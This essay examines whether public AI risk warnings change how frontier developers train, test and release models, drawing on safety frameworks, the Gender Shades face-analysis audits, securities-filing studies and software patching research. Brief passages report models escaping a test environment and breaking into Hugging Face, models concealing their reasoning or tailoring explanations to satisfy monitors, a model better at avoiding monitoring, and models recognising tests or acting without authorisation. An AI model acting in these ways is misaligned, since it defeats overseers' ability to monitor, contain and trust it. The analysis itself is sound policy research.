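# Whether Public Warnings About AI Risk Change How Developers Build and Release Models

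## What counts as a warning, and what counts as a change

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of these companies, counts a system as frontier while it stays within a fixed lag, say a year, of the best one. The companies, their employees and outside researchers publish a good deal about the dangers of these models, and employees sometimes do so in the week they resign. It is much less clear whether these warnings lead a developer to train, test or release a model differently, especially when the warning came from another developer.

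Much of AI safety policy assumes that public warnings change how developers build and release models. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised public transparency about how they assess and manage severe risks, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. Belfield (2025), who quotes and examines these commitments in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, expects accountability to follow, because outsiders can compare what a company announced before training with what it had done by release. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) go further in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, arguing that other developers could revise their own safety rules in light of a reported risk, and that scrutiny would push the less cautious ones to spend more on safety.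 Even if developers don't respond in this way, governments may still learn something from the reports.

### Warnings, disclosures, pledges and calls

A risk warning is a public statement that a model, or a kind of model, can cause a named harm or has a named fault. A disclosure is any publication of safety information, whether or not it warns of anything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) spends some sixty pages on misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its developer did not intend). The main steps of its argument are reassurances that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that unknown severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. But in the report's list of limitations, Anthropic gives a hedged warning that its models may recognise tests as tests more often than it believes. Because one document can contain both warnings and reassurances,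 it makes more sense to count statements than documents.

A pledge is a developer's statement of what it will or won't do. A call is a request for others to act. In a July 2026 letter, for example, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories asked for tools to slow automated AI development (Fortune, 2026).

One text can mix nearly all of these. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of November 2026, discusses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of unseen text (lower is better). It disclosed internal log-perplexity figures, measured on OpenAI's own code, of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce new results in mathematics. It warned that between 0.68 and 0.70 developers should expect further transformative capabilities, which they may not be testing for, and should expect their current methods of checking a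 model's alignment to become even less reliable. It also called for all developers to commit to limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. It did not promise that OpenAI would stop at such a limit if other developers did not.

Developers issue many of the warnings about their own models, in safety documents, executives' essays and, lately, securities filings. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in its share-offering prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Rivals sometimes warn together. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) mentions a statement by OpenAI, Anthropic and more than a hundred other companies that time was running out to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. But OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether AI will eliminate much white-collar work, according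 to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

Outside testers are in a weaker position because they can examine only what a company lets them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore asks that developers' safety claims be verified using secure access to non-public information. Testers also don't always issue warnings. According to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

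Staff warn on social media or through reporters. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports his post and notes that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him. Two months later, Axios cited more than two dozen sources on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said some of these models had concealed how they reached their answers or given explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's summary of the story, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, notes that Axios did not name the employees who feared that executives would put profit first, and readers can do little to check an unnamed person's account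 of an unreleased model.

### The documents

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, stating its intended uses, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a card of one or two pages with nine sections, including intended use, ethical considerations and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues wanted test results broken down by group (age, sex, skin type and combinations of these), because commercial face-analysis systems had made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and these errors were discovered only after the products were in use. The section on unsuitable uses was inspired by warning labels on food and toys, and its warnings were mostly about which jobs users should not give a model. But Mitchell and colleagues also listed other developers among the readers, who might consult a card when deciding how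 to train their own systems. They accepted that a developer might be unable to describe its training data.

System cards are the longer form that laboratories publish for frontier models, with safety tests and safeguards. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, describes them as covering intended uses, limitations and the results of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and cites OpenAI's card for the image generator DALL-E 2 as an example. According to the workshop, a weakness of the cards is that outsiders have difficulty verifying the results. Risk also depends on what surrounds a model, so there is a case for examining the whole system, an idea that *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising. GPT-5, for example, combined a fast model, a reasoning model, smaller fallback versions and a router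 that chose among them, according to tairc's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*. The names of these documents vary, and *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* treats Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's "Safety & Preparedness Report" as the same sort of document.

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards before training or release continues. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Frameworks usually make conditional pledges. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a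 known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI pledges not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A framework leads to a warning only when a company announces that a model has reached a threshold. That announcement will often come in a system card, since OpenAI also pledges, in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying, with any redactions it thinks necessary.

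An incident report is a published account of a real event in which a model did harm or acted outside its permission. This definition is broader than the AI Incident Database's, which held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote but covers only tangible harms from deployed systems, not near misses. OpenAI's acknowledgement that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face is an incident report, and would be one even if the intrusion had damaged nothing. Such reports also interpret the facts, and the interpretation may later change. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its own models' intrusions were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Thezvi notes that Anthropic later walked back the letter.

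### Four kinds of change

Developers can change what they publish, how they train or test a model, who gets access to it, and how quickly they build and release it. A good deal of the disagreement about warnings comes from treating these changes as the same.

Changes in publication are probably the easiest to make. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, in addition to the system cards that accompany new models. The reports are a real change in what outsiders can read, but they don't alter the models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

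Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 included all the other kinds of change. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, which is a change in access. The company had also changed its pace by postponing the pre-training of its next frontier model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) gives this as a delay of at least six weeks, which Amodei called substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. The company was also changing its training by reworking the data and the simulated tasks on which its models practise. All of this is Anthropic's own account, including Amodei's statement that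 no safety incident had prompted the delay.

Some measures could fit more than one category. A classifier, a smaller program that blocks dangerous questions or answers, counts here as a change in access because it limits what most users can get from the main model without altering how that model was trained, and because Anthropic exempts some trusted users from it. The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview also counts as a change in access.

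A developer can also change one practice without changing the others. A company may withhold a model from the public but still use it internally, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Pauses can also be partial. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training, but that both were said to be working on more powerful models at the same time. Some changes may also make developers less cautious. GovAI hoped that other companies would copy Anthropic's risk reports, but feared that they would use Anthropic's looser commitments as an excuse to weaken their own.

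### Binding oneself and moving others

A developer that publishes a danger and ties a safeguard to it makes it awkward for itself to carry on as before, but others may not change what they do. Anthropic (2026) made the same distinction when it reviewed its first two and a half years with a safety framework. It had hoped for an "internal forcing function", meaning that staff would treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. It had also hoped that rivals would adopt similar rules in a race to the top, and that agreement about risk would grow as models crossed its thresholds.

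Anthropic judges that its framework fulfilled the first hope. The framework led it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, and it activated the stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. On the hope of a race to the top, Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, which is a change in publication, and that some companies added comparable classifiers, which is a change in access. The framework mostly did not lead to agreement about risk. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, though it admits that this evidence was a weak case for other companies to act.

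The two questions are now linked, because part of Anthropic's commitment depends on its rivals. Its policy separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to follow alone. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

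Employees and outside testers do not control a developer's decisions. The signatories of the July letter could not bind their employers, so even a change at their own company would mean they had influenced someone else's decision. Fortune wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to the letter, though both companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation.

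### Two hard cases

A system card that reports a danger on the day a model is released is a warning, because it names a fault or a harm. But the release has gone ahead, and if the company publishes a card with every model, the card is not a change in publication either. The developer may well have acted on the test result before the release, by adding a safeguard or holding the model back for a month. In that case the private result caused the change, and the card only records it. Any effect of the published warning has to come after the release, in new restrictions on access, in the next model, or at another company.

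GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is close to this case. Axios reported the next day that the model performed better than its predecessors and was better at avoiding monitoring, and the point about monitoring is a warning. The release is evidence against warnings having an effect only for someone who expected the fault to prevent the release, and it doesn't show what OpenAI or its rivals did next.

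The other awkward case is the warning that also serves as an advertisement. A later Fortune (2026) article on Coxon's resignation says sceptics have seen companies' talk of danger as part of a push to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his own post was a marketing stunt. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives some idea of why the suspicion persists. Its "six facts" about AI include a model so powerful that its maker would not release it to the public, a reason for withholding a product that also makes it look impressive.

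The definition depends on content, so a statement that names a harm is a warning even if its author stands to gain from it. Some statements that pass for warnings don't meet this definition. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people could eventually see Astra as the start of artificial general intelligence, which is a claim about power that names no harm. Sam Altman's ominous remark in the same week that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" also names no harm or fault. Motive does matter when considering how others will respond. OpenAI's perplexity essay acknowledged that its figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. A competitor that reads a warning mainly as news of a rival's lead may decide to hurry, which would also count as a change of pace.

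## How to tell whether a warning caused a change

A warning caused a change if the developer would have acted differently without it. Suppose a laboratory publishes test results showing that its new model can help with break-ins, and a month later a rival limits access to its own model. The results may have alarmed the rival, or it may have decided on the limit before they were published. Crediting the warning requires some reason to think the rival would have released its model more widely if the results had stayed private.

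A warning can be one of several causes of a change. Developers often make partial changes, such as delaying a release by six weeks or limiting it to a smaller group of users. A warning counts as a cause if it made the delay longer or the group smaller than it would otherwise have been. Researchers can't observe what the same company would have done in the same month without the warning, so they have to estimate it, and the estimate can go wrong in several ways.

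### Rival explanations

The same event may lead to both a warning and a change. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating incidents when they took steps to pause training. Those incidents might have led executives to take these steps even without the employees' letter of July 2026. If the incidents also encouraged employees to sign the letter, they were a common cause of both.

A company may also have begun a change before the warning. This is a bigger concern for changes to training than for changes to access, because a company prepares training data for months but can quickly restrict who uses a model. If a retrained model appears two weeks after a warning, it is probably mostly the result of earlier decisions, though the warning may well have influenced what the company wrote about the model.

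Pressure from law or customers can also cause a change. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from outside frontier AI. Cruise, a robotaxi company, recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to regulators, courts and the press. Sometimes, though, a warning alerted the regulator. The warning is then still a cause, because the regulator would have done nothing without it, but the same warning might achieve nothing in a country with no such regulator.

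Finally, a company may change only its wording, which can look like progress to anyone counting statements. American companies' statements about cybersecurity risk were once associated with later breaches. According to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, this link weakened after the securities regulator issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include the statements regardless of their actual exposure.

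### Evidence that separates the explanations

Timing is the easiest evidence to gather, and it is better at ruling explanations out than at proving them. A change that came before anyone outside the testing team knew of the fault cannot be a response to the warning. If warned and unwarned companies all change in the same month, a common cause is likely. If a critic names companies at different times and each changes soon after it is named, the warning is a much better explanation. Slow responses are harder to attribute to a warning because many other things that could explain the change have happened in the meantime. According to *AI auditing* (2024), a review of such investigations, the effects of influential academic audits are rarely visible at publication and become apparent only gradually.

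A comparison group helps with events that affect everyone. Let W be the error rate of a company that received a warning and U the error rate of a similar company that did not. The estimated effect of the warning is

(W after − W before) − (U after − U before).

The second bracket estimates how much the warned company would have changed without the warning. This method, called difference in differences, requires four measurements and assumes the two companies would otherwise have changed by about the same amount. Hardly any frontier developer is truly unwarned, since they can all read a public warning. The nearest substitute is a company the warning did not name or a task it did not cover.

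The developer's own records would often be enough to tell whether a warning caused a change. A plan dated before the warning would show that the change was already coming, and the minutes of a launch meeting might show what changed people's minds. Outsiders seldom see either and usually have to rely on public statements. Anthropic, for instance, has said that it reviewed its own systems because of OpenAI's disclosure. That is better evidence than timing alone, but it is still the company's account of its own motives. A company may credit a warning to look responsive, or deny its influence to look as if it had foreseen the problem.

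### Gender Shades and the audit that followed it

The best evidence about AI products comes from face analysis, where outside researchers measured the fault before and after the warning. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that labels a face as male or female. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted them by sex and by skin type on a six-point scale from dermatology. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose service is called Face++. All three services made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error rate was 20.8% for this group and zero for lighter-skinned men. IBM's rates were 34.7% and 0.3%.

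The companies received the warning privately on 19 December 2017, in a version of the paper that did not identify them. The New York Times wrote about the results on 9 February 2018, and the published paper named all three companies. Buolamwini described their replies in WGBH's *Addressing gender and racial bias in facial recognition technology* (2018). IBM answered on the day she wrote, invited her to its headquarters, recreated her study and asked her to audit its system. Microsoft thanked her in the new year for raising the matter. She heard nothing from Face++.

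In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs, which they had not shared with any company. They also tested two services that the first audit had left out, one from Amazon and one from Kairos, a small face-recognition firm. The table shows the percentage of faces that each service mislabelled. The 2018 figures for Microsoft, Face++ and IBM are rounded and calculated from the reductions and gaps that the second audit found.

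| Company | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ (named) | 9.9 | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM (named) | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Amazon (not named) | unknown | 8.66 | unknown | 31.37 |
| Kairos (not named) | unknown | 6.60 | unknown | 22.50 |

(The overall 2017 figures for Microsoft and Face++ are a tenth of a point lower here than in the original audit.)

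The improvements are too large to be luck. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the sample, or about 271 people. Microsoft went from mislabelling roughly 56 of them to about four. The error rate for this group fell by 19.3 percentage points at Microsoft, 30.4 at Face++ and 17.7 at IBM. The error rate for lighter-skinned men, which was already low, fell by at most 0.3 points.

For darker-skinned women, the three named companies' average error rate fell from 30.0% in 2017 to 7.5% in 2018. The average for Amazon and Kairos in 2018 was 26.9%. The 19.4-point difference in 2018 may overstate the effect of being named, because it compares the companies only after the audit. If Amazon and Kairos had been worse all along, some of the difference would have existed without any audit.

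The formula requires four measurements, and one of them, the performance of Amazon and Kairos in 2017, is missing. Nobody had tested them on these photographs then. The first audit covered only Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The paper on the second audit states that the earlier performance of Amazon and Kairos was unknown, so it could draw no conclusion about how fast they had improved.

The gap weakens the evidence less than it might seem to. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace and the audit had no effect, Amazon and Kairos would also have improved by 22.5 percentage points on average. Their average error rate would then have started at about 49.4%, roughly the rate for random guessing between two answers. If improvement was proportional instead, Amazon and Kairos would have removed three-quarters of their errors, as the named companies did, which would require a starting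 error rate above 100%. A uniform trend is therefore a poor explanation of the averages. The argument is weaker for IBM alone, because Kairos could have improved by IBM's 17.7 points from a starting error rate of 40.2%, which is high but not implausible.

This arithmetic can't rule out that the named companies would have improved faster anyway. Buolamwini and Gebru chose Microsoft and IBM partly because both had invested heavily in AI and held large market shares. Perhaps such companies replace their models more often. Amazon was also large and rich, which counts somewhat against this idea, but it is only one company. The comparison group wasn't chosen at random either. Raji and Buolamwini included Amazon after its promotion of face recognition to the police became public, and Kairos because it had publicly responded to the first audit.

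Kairos had also heard the warning, even though it wasn't about Kairos. Its founder had written about the audit and seemed to take the problem seriously. Comparing the companies that critics named with those they didn't therefore measures the effect of being singled out more than the effect of a warning existing. Kairos is the closer parallel to a developer that reads about somebody else's faulty model, and six months after publication it still mislabelled more than a fifth of darker-skinned women.

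### Dates, statements and a misleading figure

The timing is fairly consistent with the audit having prompted the new releases. IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. IBM's release came only two weeks after the newspaper article, which is little time to rebuild and release a product, and IBM had been working with Buolamwini since December. The private notice therefore probably influenced IBM more than the publicity did. However, IBM would have known that the findings would likely be published, and this may have been part of the reason it moved so quickly.

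Microsoft and IBM both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions, which is evidence against these being routine updates. In June, news coverage such as *Less biased facial recognition?* (2018) reported Microsoft's improvement alongside the published findings. One of the two auditors, Timnit Gebru, worked at Microsoft Research, so Microsoft may also have learned about the problem informally. Face++ is the hardest of the three to interpret. It released its new version one day after Microsoft, too soon to have copied Microsoft, and gave no known explanation, though nobody searched the Chinese press for one.

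The companies' statements were a poor guide to how much they had improved. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women from its own version of the test, while the outside retest found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, whereas the auditors counted every answer. The error rate had fallen since 2017, but by less than 18 points according to the auditors' figure, compared with about 31 according to IBM's.

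### Amazon's turn

The second audit named Amazon. A third, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, in October 2019, this time using photographs of 80 celebrities. The difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups when labelling faces as male or female was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.10 for Clarifai. Raji and colleagues note that Amazon and Microsoft had released new versions after being audited.

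Amazon's difference on the parliamentary photographs in 2018 had been 31.37 points. Subtracting 0.50 from that doesn't reliably measure its improvement, because celebrity photographs may be easier to classify. They weren't easy for every system, though, since Clarifai did badly on them. Amazon had a large gap before critics named it and a tiny one afterward, and its improvement came about a year after Microsoft's. An industry-wide cause would have to explain why the two companies improved at different times and why Clarifai was still so far behind. Clarifai had no earlier measurement either, so we can't tell whether it also improved, but seeing the same pattern at a second company makes the audits a much more convincing cause.

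The companies had not fixed everything. Raji and colleagues also asked the services to estimate age, counting an answer as correct if it fell within eight years of the truth. On this task, which earlier audits hadn't examined, the accuracy gap between groups was 29.47 points at Microsoft and 29.10 at Amazon. Companies seem to correct the fault that an audit publishes and leave related ones alone, though Raji and colleagues say only that their results may imply this. Age is harder to judge from a photograph, and without an earlier test nobody knows whether those gaps had once been wider.

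### Why the companies stopped selling to the police

In June 2020, IBM stopped selling face recognition, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to the police until a federal law regulated it. These restrictions on access were a much more drastic change than training a better model.

The announcements came within weeks of one another, during nationwide protests against racism and police violence, and more than two years after the first audit. This timing is what we would expect if the announcements had a common cause. Amazon had previously defended the technology when a civil liberties group criticised it. Error rates can't explain the company's reversal, because by October 2019 it had almost closed the gap that the auditors had measured. If accuracy had been the companies' main concern, they would have had more reason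 to stop selling in 2018.

Still, the protests don't explain everything. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) traces IBM's decision partly to the 2018 audit, though it acknowledges that the decision can look like a reaction to the protests. Between 2018 and 2020, Amazon shareholders cited the audit's results in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to the police, and then-Senator Kamala Harris cited them in letters to federal agencies. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, meanwhile, were among the first cities to restrict or ban the technology. Most likely, the audit gave campaigners an argument to use against these companies, and the protests made it urgent. The companies almost certainly wouldn't have acted in June 2020 without the protests, but it is impossible to say with any confidence whether they would have acted then without the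 audit.

### What companies write after something goes wrong

The face-analysis audits are famous because they had an effect, so they are not representative of audits in general. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations come to abandon algorithms, concludes that large, targeted audits were highly effective in getting them to do so. But a study of abandonment can't show how many audits failed to cause it. *AI auditing* gives some reason to think many did, since it describes academic audits as mostly aimed at publication and seldom tied to real-world consequences.

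Allmendinger and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a large set of incidents, regardless of what happened afterwards. They collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems had caused harm and 18,229 securities filings from 328 companies registered in the United States. Companies must list their material risks in these filings, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and may face legal liability for misleading statements. For 1,901 incidents, there were filings from both before and after. Two language models sorted incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and human coders checked samples. The researchers then checked whether the company had mentioned the relevant type of risk before the incident and whether it mentioned it in its next filing.

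For half of the incidents (950), the company did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after the incident. For 845, it mentioned the risk both before and after. For only 99, about 5%, the risk first appeared in the filings after the incident. Companies that had already mentioned a risk rarely said more about it. In 23 cases, about 1% of all the incidents, they revised the passage to refer to the technology, product or harm involved, and in another ten they reported the incident itself.

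Many of the earlier mentions in company filings were so general that companies had little reason to rewrite them after an incident. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat began to make things up in long conversations, the matching passage in the company's filing read "AI algorithms may be flawed." If a match had required the passage to describe the particular kind of system, even more of the incidents would have counted as unmentioned.

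Companies began to write much more about AI risk, and Allmendinger and colleagues tried to find out why. If companies learn from the first one to disclose a risk, the practice should spread gradually. If they are all responding to one event, they should start disclosing the risk at about the same time, no matter how long ago the first company did. To test this, the researchers recorded which risks appeared in the filings in force in each quarter from 2016 to the autumn of 2026. Between 240 and 316 companies had such a filing in any one quarter.

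Tesla disclosed two kinds of AI risk in February 2016, and Microsoft disclosed five in August 2018, but at the end of 2022 no more than 5% of companies mentioned any of Microsoft's five. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the share of companies disclosing any AI harm rose from 13% to 46% in two years and reached 57% by the third quarter of 2026. Researchers counted 972 instances of a company starting to disclose a type of risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, and more than a quarter came in the first three months of 2024. Since companies began disclosing so many types of risk at around the same time, a shared shock explains the pattern better than imitation of Tesla or Microsoft.

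A change that follows a warning may have another cause. Six months after the newspaper article about the face-analysis audit, Microsoft's 2018 filing warned that datasets might "contain biased information". The same filing also introduced risks to privacy and employment, which the audit hadn't tested. A general review of what could go wrong with AI would explain the whole list, and only Microsoft's records could show whether the audit prompted that review.

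The timing test is good evidence against slow imitation, but weaker evidence against quick imitation after 2022. Most companies file their main list of risks once a year, so a company that copied a rival's report from early 2023 would do so in early 2024, when another company might be responding late to ChatGPT's release. Only 6% of the first disclosures followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year, while 98% followed one at another company. Allmendinger and colleagues concede that incidents at other companies are too common to show whether a company was learning from others or responding to the common shock. They also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from that of the new regulations that followed it in Europe and the United States.

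The study's larger limitation is that it measures what companies disclose, not whether they change their models. In April 2026, hackers manipulated Meta's support chatbot into giving them control of Instagram accounts. Meta's January filing had already mentioned the risk of AI agents being manipulated, and the revision in its next filing added nothing specific to the incident. The study can't show whether Meta fixed the chatbot, since Meta could have done so without changing the filing, or changed the filing without fixing the chatbot. The study also starts from incidents, most of which were not preceded or followed by anything that counts here as a risk warning. And it leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

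Disclosure can change conduct in some industries. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after mine operators had to report safety records in financial filings. Those researchers could measure the change by counting injuries. Measuring the effect of a warning on frontier models would require comparable tests of models before and after the warning, including models from companies it did not name.

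## The argument that published warnings move other developers

The belief that one company's warning can change another company's models combines several claims, and it is possible to accept some of them and reject others. Taken step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. The warning tells other developers something they didn't know, or something they knew and can no longer ignore.
2. People whose response matters to those developers (staff, customers, investors, officials) notice it.
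3. Their response would cost the developers more than changing would.
4. The developers then change their models or how they release them, and not only what they write.

A warning can sometimes work without the middle two steps. A developer that learns of a danger it had missed may fix it because it doesn't want to hurt anyone, even if no customer ever hears about it. But if the developer already knew about the fault and left it alone, the warning has to work through pressure from other people, which needs all four steps. If each step had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all four would hold only 24% of the time. The 70% is invented, but it shows how every step of an argument can seem likely while the argument still fails for most warnings.

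### Amodei's race to the top

The best-known version of this argument for AI is what Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes Anthropic's aim as showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety. He explained how he expects this to work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay of training. He expects other companies to be able to adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and to be encouraged to match its responsible practices because these attract the best researchers. He also expects detailed public analyses of risk to help society oversee the industry.

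Amodei is most specific about recruiting. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. Whenever such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected that X was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies nearly always start to take X much more seriously, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

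A company that loses a researcher to a rival often has to guess why, and may well blame the salary. From the candidate's message, the company learns that someone noticed the practice and that it has already lost a researcher by not having it. Frontier developers also compete for a fairly small number of people, so a handful of refusals could plausibly worry an executive more than thousands of complaints from users.

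But this is Amodei's own account of his company's good influence. He names neither the practices nor the companies, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. He is also badly placed to know, because the best evidence is in the refused-offer records of the companies his recruits turned down. Those records could show how often candidates mentioned a particular practice, and whether the company had started planning for it before anyone mentioned it.

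Candidates may also misstate their reasons. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that people who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite X whether or not it was decisive, misleading other companies about how much X matters to recruits. A rival might still adopt X as a result, but the pressure would fade once it found that it was losing just as many researchers. The mechanism can also work in reverse. A researcher who turns Anthropic down for a company that releases models faster, and tells Anthropic why, puts pressure on it to release faster.

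Amodei has given one concrete example of rivals following Anthropic, its safety framework. In a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, transcribed as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. In a later review, Anthropic claims this only for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A request from the British government may also have prompted all three companies. It asked leading companies to set out policies of this kind before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, less than two months after Anthropic published its framework, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written theirs anyway. Amodei acknowledged in the same interview that Anthropic sometimes follows the others.

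Even if rivals copy Anthropic's practices, the race could leave everyone less safe. Amodei concedes "a real tension" here, because a leading company can do more to improve others' practices, but being ahead also accelerates the field. Thezvi argues more bluntly that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so induces other companies to do both. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers Anthropic's idea of the top woefully inadequate, and especially since Amodei admits that a company in second place can have some of the same influence.

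Sympathetic readers have also found the idea strange. In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, Bau (2026) took it to mean building the most powerful AI first so that a careful company sets the norms for everyone else. He admired Anthropic but thought this rationale sounded odd and rather convenient. Amodei has since denied that he means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. But by his account Anthropic has more influence when it is ahead, so the misreading is understandable.

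Anthropic also has commercial interests at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is currently winning the commercial race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. He mainly objects to letting the industry regulate itself, but the same interests are a reason to want outside evidence before accepting that Anthropic's success makes its rivals safer.

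Finally, the recruits in Amodei's argument cite companies' practices, and a warning is only sometimes a practice. Some researchers may well prefer a company that is candid about danger. A rival that wants to hire them would then start publishing its own warnings, but it wouldn't have to change its models. For Anthropic's warning to make a rival's model safer this way, recruits would have to cite the safeguard that dealt with the danger. If Amodei is right about recruiting, that is good evidence that safeguards can spread between companies, but much weaker evidence that warnings spread them.

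### Software flaws and the speed of repair

Researchers have measured the separate steps of the argument in other industries, where companies face similar choices and there are more cases to count. One of these industries is software, where people who find security flaws have long argued over whether to tell only the product's maker or everyone.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) found that disclosing a software flaw publicly made the vendor 137% more likely to release a patch to fix it. If a vendor had a 10% chance of patching a secret flaw in a given week, this would imply a chance of about 24% once the flaw was public. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The study combined records from SecurityFocus, a website that listed flaws, and CERT/CC, an American centre that passes reports of flaws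 to vendors.

Much of this effect probably comes from pressure. A vendor may already know about a flaw because CERT/CC or the finder told it privately. The vendor then learns nothing new from publication, but customers can see the problem and attackers can exploit it. So the result mostly supports the second half of the first premise, that a company can no longer ignore what it already knew.

The source of the warning seems to matter too. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled, and Arora and colleagues think this might be because the centre has stronger lines of communication with vendors and provides valuable analysis. An AI laboratory may likewise act faster on a danger reported by a trusted body, with enough technical detail to reproduce it, than on one it reads about in an essay.

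The published flaws weren't a random sample, so the exact figures may be biased. People may go public because a vendor has been slow, which would make disclosure look less effective than it is. Or they may publish mostly flaws that are easy to fix, which would make it look more effective than it is.

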